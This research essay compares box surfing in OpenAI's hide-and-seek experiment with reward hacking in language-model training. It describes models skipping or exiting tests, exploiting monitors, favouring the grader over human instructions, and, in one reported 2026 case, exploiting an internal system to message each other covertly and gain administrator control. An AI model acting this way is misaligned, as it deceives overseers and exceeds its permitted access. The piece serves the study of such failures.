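However, surprise is weak evidence that an exploit emerged late. Engineers usually block the exploits they can foresee, so most of those that remain will be surprising, whether they emerge early or late in a run. An exploit also becomes less surprising once it is known. OpenAI's researchers discovered the early exit during training, but other researchers now deliberately describe it to models.

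### Does one exploit lead to the next?

Only one of the six stages in the main hide-and-seek game involved a physics exploit, so the game doesn't show a series of exploits. It does clearly show how one strategy can cause another, because surfing on boxes became worthwhile for the seekers only after the hiders had locked the ramps away. The seekers even used the locked ramps to climb onto the boxes.

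A simpler arena in the 2019 paper fits this explanation. It had a single room in one corner, and agents could lock boxes but not ramps. According to Baker and colleagues, the hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors, which left the seekers nothing to climb. They describe no later strategy in this arena. This isn't a clean test, because the arena also had only two boxes and the hiders often needed both for the doors.

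In OpenAI's frontier run, the early exit and the skipped tests each spread until engineers patched them. Baker and colleagues report no control run in which the engineers left the first bug alone, so it is unclear whether blocking one hack led to the other or whether the other would have spread anyway. The smaller experiment by Beigi and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that patching one hack can cause a model to switch to another.

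A patch such as the exit-bug fix also differs from the hiders' defence, because it removes one way of getting the reward without giving the model a new way to skip tests. But a monitor adds something new that can have flaws. *Steering RL Training* reports some cases in which the model learned to exploit flaws in monitors meant to stop it from hacking. These cases resemble the locked ramps more closely than an ordinary patch does.

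Rogero describes a more serious case, citing a talk by Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton. For over two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

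The new method replaced something the models had lost, so the patch probably prompted it. But the models had also exploited the system during two months of training, which may have taught them to look for exploits. Without a comparison run, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

### Where the pressure comes from

The biggest structural difference between hide-and-seek and language-model training is that hiders adapt, unlike a fixed set of tests. The closest equivalents to an opponent in language-model training, such as the Qwen Team's updated monitor, only partly remove this difference.

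Both kinds of training make exploits more attractive when ordinary methods fail. In one of the frontier rollouts shown by Baker and colleagues, the agent repeatedly tried and failed to write a correct program, then wrote code that returned the error codes needed to pass the tests. The task was hard enough to make this worthwhile without any opponent.

An opponent can also adapt after the exploit appears. The hiders lost reward to surfing seekers, which gave them an incentive to learn a defence, and they learned one about 78 million episodes later. A fixed test suite doesn't change when a model exploits it, so in ordinary language-model training somebody has to supply the remedy, as OpenAI's engineers did. The comparison could therefore mislead a developer into expecting further training to correct a hack.

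### What the learner knows at the start

The seekers began with random weights, so they had no prior information about boxes or ramps. A language model usually starts reinforcement learning after training on a great deal of text about software testing, and probably some about cheating on tests.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes close to testing what this changes. It adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple games designed to expose unsafe behaviour in reinforcement learning agents, so that language models can play them as text. The models exploited the games without any training on them, earning high visible rewards but doing poorly on hidden safety objectives.

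This shows that a language model doesn't always need a period of discovery, even in tasks from the same tradition as hide-and-seek. It is weaker evidence of deliberate cheating, because a model that sees only the visible reward may reasonably assume that maximising it is the task.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) has better evidence on that question. When METR, which evaluates AI models, caught models exploiting its scoring code, the models could also recognise that users wouldn't want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked. On one task, according to a table that Rogero reproduces, METR tried several additions to the prompt:

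| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |

The differences between the prompts may be due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the hacking. A seeker could not disregard such a request, because it has no representation of what its designers intended.

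A language model can also switch from honest work to hacking within a single rollout, as in the error-code case, without any change to its weights. The seekers, by contrast, needed many episodes of weight updates to learn surfing. So when a hack first appears in language-model training, the model may have learned something new, or it may have met a situation in which it was already inclined to cheat.

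A model that already knows about a hack doesn't always use it early in training, as the GPT-OSS models in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues showed. When such a model goes a long time without hacking, it may lack the inclination or the skill rather than the knowledge.

A model's inclination to hack can also change during training. Rogero summarises an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grader prefer, then tested what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. If a model comes to favour the grader in general, several hacks could become more common at the same time. The seekers had no representation of a grader described to them by people, so hide-and-seek is no guide to this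 kind of late change.

### Is box surfing a reward hack?

The argument against calling box surfing a reward hack is that a seeker that surfs into a fort really does see a hider, and the rules don't specify how it must get there. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced Victoria Krakovna's list of cases, describes gaming as a solution that meets the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. By that standard, box surfing does solve the problem, because the hiders are no longer hidden.

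Seekers who surf on boxes still find the hiders, but a model that skips a test leaves the user with a feature that doesn't work. Someone could see this difference from the results alone, without knowing how they were reached.

The hacks also differ in what they interfere with. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers often assume an agent can't affect the specification of its own task. That assumption is safe for an agent confined to a simulator, and the seekers had no way to change how the game checked lines of sight. But the language model's program runs alongside the tests and can stop them from running. This makes its hack closer to what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, where an agent manipulates the physical representation of its objective.

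Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, include the training environment in the specification of a task. They count a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground as a case of gaming, although the robot did move. In their view, the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption that the designers probably never thought to state, rather than the bug itself. The hide-and-seek designers presumably assumed that an agent needs something to push against.

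Box surfing also looks more like a hack given the purpose of the experiment. Baker and colleagues wanted to show that competition can lead to physically grounded skills relevant to humans. If success at hide-and-seek was a proxy for skills that would work in the real world, box surfing improved performance on the proxy without providing such a skill.

Whether a surprising strategy in hide-and-seek counts as a reward hack depends on what the designers wanted from the game. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher who is only testing a learning algorithm may be pleased when it finds a loophole, because this shows that the algorithm is good at pursuing its objective. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from loopholes, such as a robot flipping a Lego brick over instead of stacking it, to inventive solutions, such as Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo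 played it against Lee Sedol. They acknowledge that there is no objective way to separate the two.

Box surfing exploits the simulator, but it is not a reward hack if a reward hack has to leave the intended task undone, at least when the task is to win at hide-and-seek. This classification is the more useful one here because it separates box surfing from skipping tests. Checking whether the code works would expose the skipped tests, but seekers who surf do find the hiders, so checking for that would not expose the surfing.

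The March 2026 post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the cases differently. It uses "misspecified-reward exploitation" for training that reinforces a strategy the developers would have preferred not to reward, and "task gaming" for a model cheating on a task someone has described to it, whatever the cause. The skipped tests fit both terms. Box surfing fits the first if one accepts the researchers' description of it as unwanted, but it can't be task gaming because nobody described a task to the seekers.

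Correcting the simulated physics would have made box surfing impossible, but a language model might still game its tasks even if every test were corrected. In research the post cites, models learned to do so even though the training labels were perfect, or after reading documents about reward hacking. The comparison with hide-and-seek doesn't cover hacks that arise without a flaw in the reward.

### What the likeness allows one to infer

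At 300 million episodes, the seekers had gone about 190 million without a major new strategy, even though the flaw in the movement action had been there from the start. The absence of an exploit so far was therefore poor evidence that none would appear later in training, and the same is true for language models. A sample of rollouts can show that a hack is rare in the policy that produced them, but further training changes the policy.

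Hide-and-seek illustrates well how reward hacks can emerge late in training, but it adds little evidence that they do so in language models, because the small experiments already show language models that rarely hack at one training step and hack most of the time 100 steps later.

A clean record is more reassuring if hacks in similar runs usually emerge early. Suppose that 50 out of 100 runs eventually develop a hack. If the onsets are spread evenly over the run, 10 of them fall in the last fifth. That leaves 60 runs still clean when the last fifth begins, each with about a 17% chance of developing a hack. If 40 of the 50 onsets fall in the last fifth, 90 runs are still clean at that point and the chance is about 44%. Developers can't use the hide-and-seek experiment to determine which of these is closer to the truth for language models, because it consists of three runs of a different kind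 of task.

Both cases also support looking for flaws before the policy finds them. An engineer could have found the flaw in the simulated physics on the first day by lifting an agent off the ground and telling it to move, and could have run a program with an early exit through OpenAI's tests before training started. Such a search will miss flaws that nobody thinks to test for, but it can catch others no matter how long the policy would take to find them.

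The comparison doesn't let us predict the order in which a language model will use exploits. In hide-and-seek, the order came from how each strategy changed the game. A language model often has several loopholes available at once, and if it has read about them, it can try them in any order. Rogero observes that agents often escalate when someone blocks an easier hack, which suggests that simple hacks will often precede elaborate ones. But that order depends on which hacks are available, and a model that can use all of them from the start may never use the elaborate ones.

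The number of exploits in hide-and-seek can't be used to predict the number in language models either. Even within hide-and-seek, six stages emerged in one arena and as few as two in others. More capable language models also may not go on to further stages. Rogero reports conflicting results on whether they hack more. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. On the benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally hacked more, except for Claude models, but on another benchmark, SpecBench, they generally hacked less.

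The timing of new strategies is the least transferable part of the comparison, because it changed greatly even between versions of hide-and-seek. In one variant, Baker and colleagues made food appear at changing places inside a central square. The hiders had to build a fort around the whole square to eat safely.

| Width of the food square, relative to the arena | Training before hiders enclosed it |
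|---|---|
| One sixth | 15 billion samples |
| One fifth | 45 billion samples |
| One quarter | Hiders settled on a small fort and ignored the food |

The timing of a behaviour in one run of one game can't be used to predict when a language model will start to hack. Making the square slightly wider tripled the training needed, and widening it slightly more stopped the behaviour from emerging. Both changes affected honest strategies, but there is no reason to think that exploits are less sensitive to such changes. Baker and colleagues also found that giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, could drastically increase the amount of experience needed. In language models, *Steering RL Training* found that running several random seeds was critical for understanding whether a countermeasure works.

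| Feature | Does the comparison hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competence before the exploit | Loosely | Seekers learned the skills for surfing during training, while language models bring most of theirs with them |
| Quiet period, then rapid spread | Not established | The hide-and-seek paper dates the wait but not the spread, and OpenAI's 2025 paper describes the spread but not the wait |
| Designers' surprise | Yes, but it says little about timing | Engineers block the exploits they foresee, so the rest are surprising whenever they appear |
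| Succession | Partly | Each hide-and-seek strategy changed the other team's task, but OpenAI's frontier run had no control without the patch |
| Source of pressure | Mostly not | Hiders adapt and eventually defend themselves, while fixed tests do neither |
| Starting knowledge | No | Seekers started from random weights, while language models may know a hack before the first step |
| What counts as an exploit | Partly | Both exploit a flaw, but surfing seekers find the hiders and skipped tests leave the program broken |
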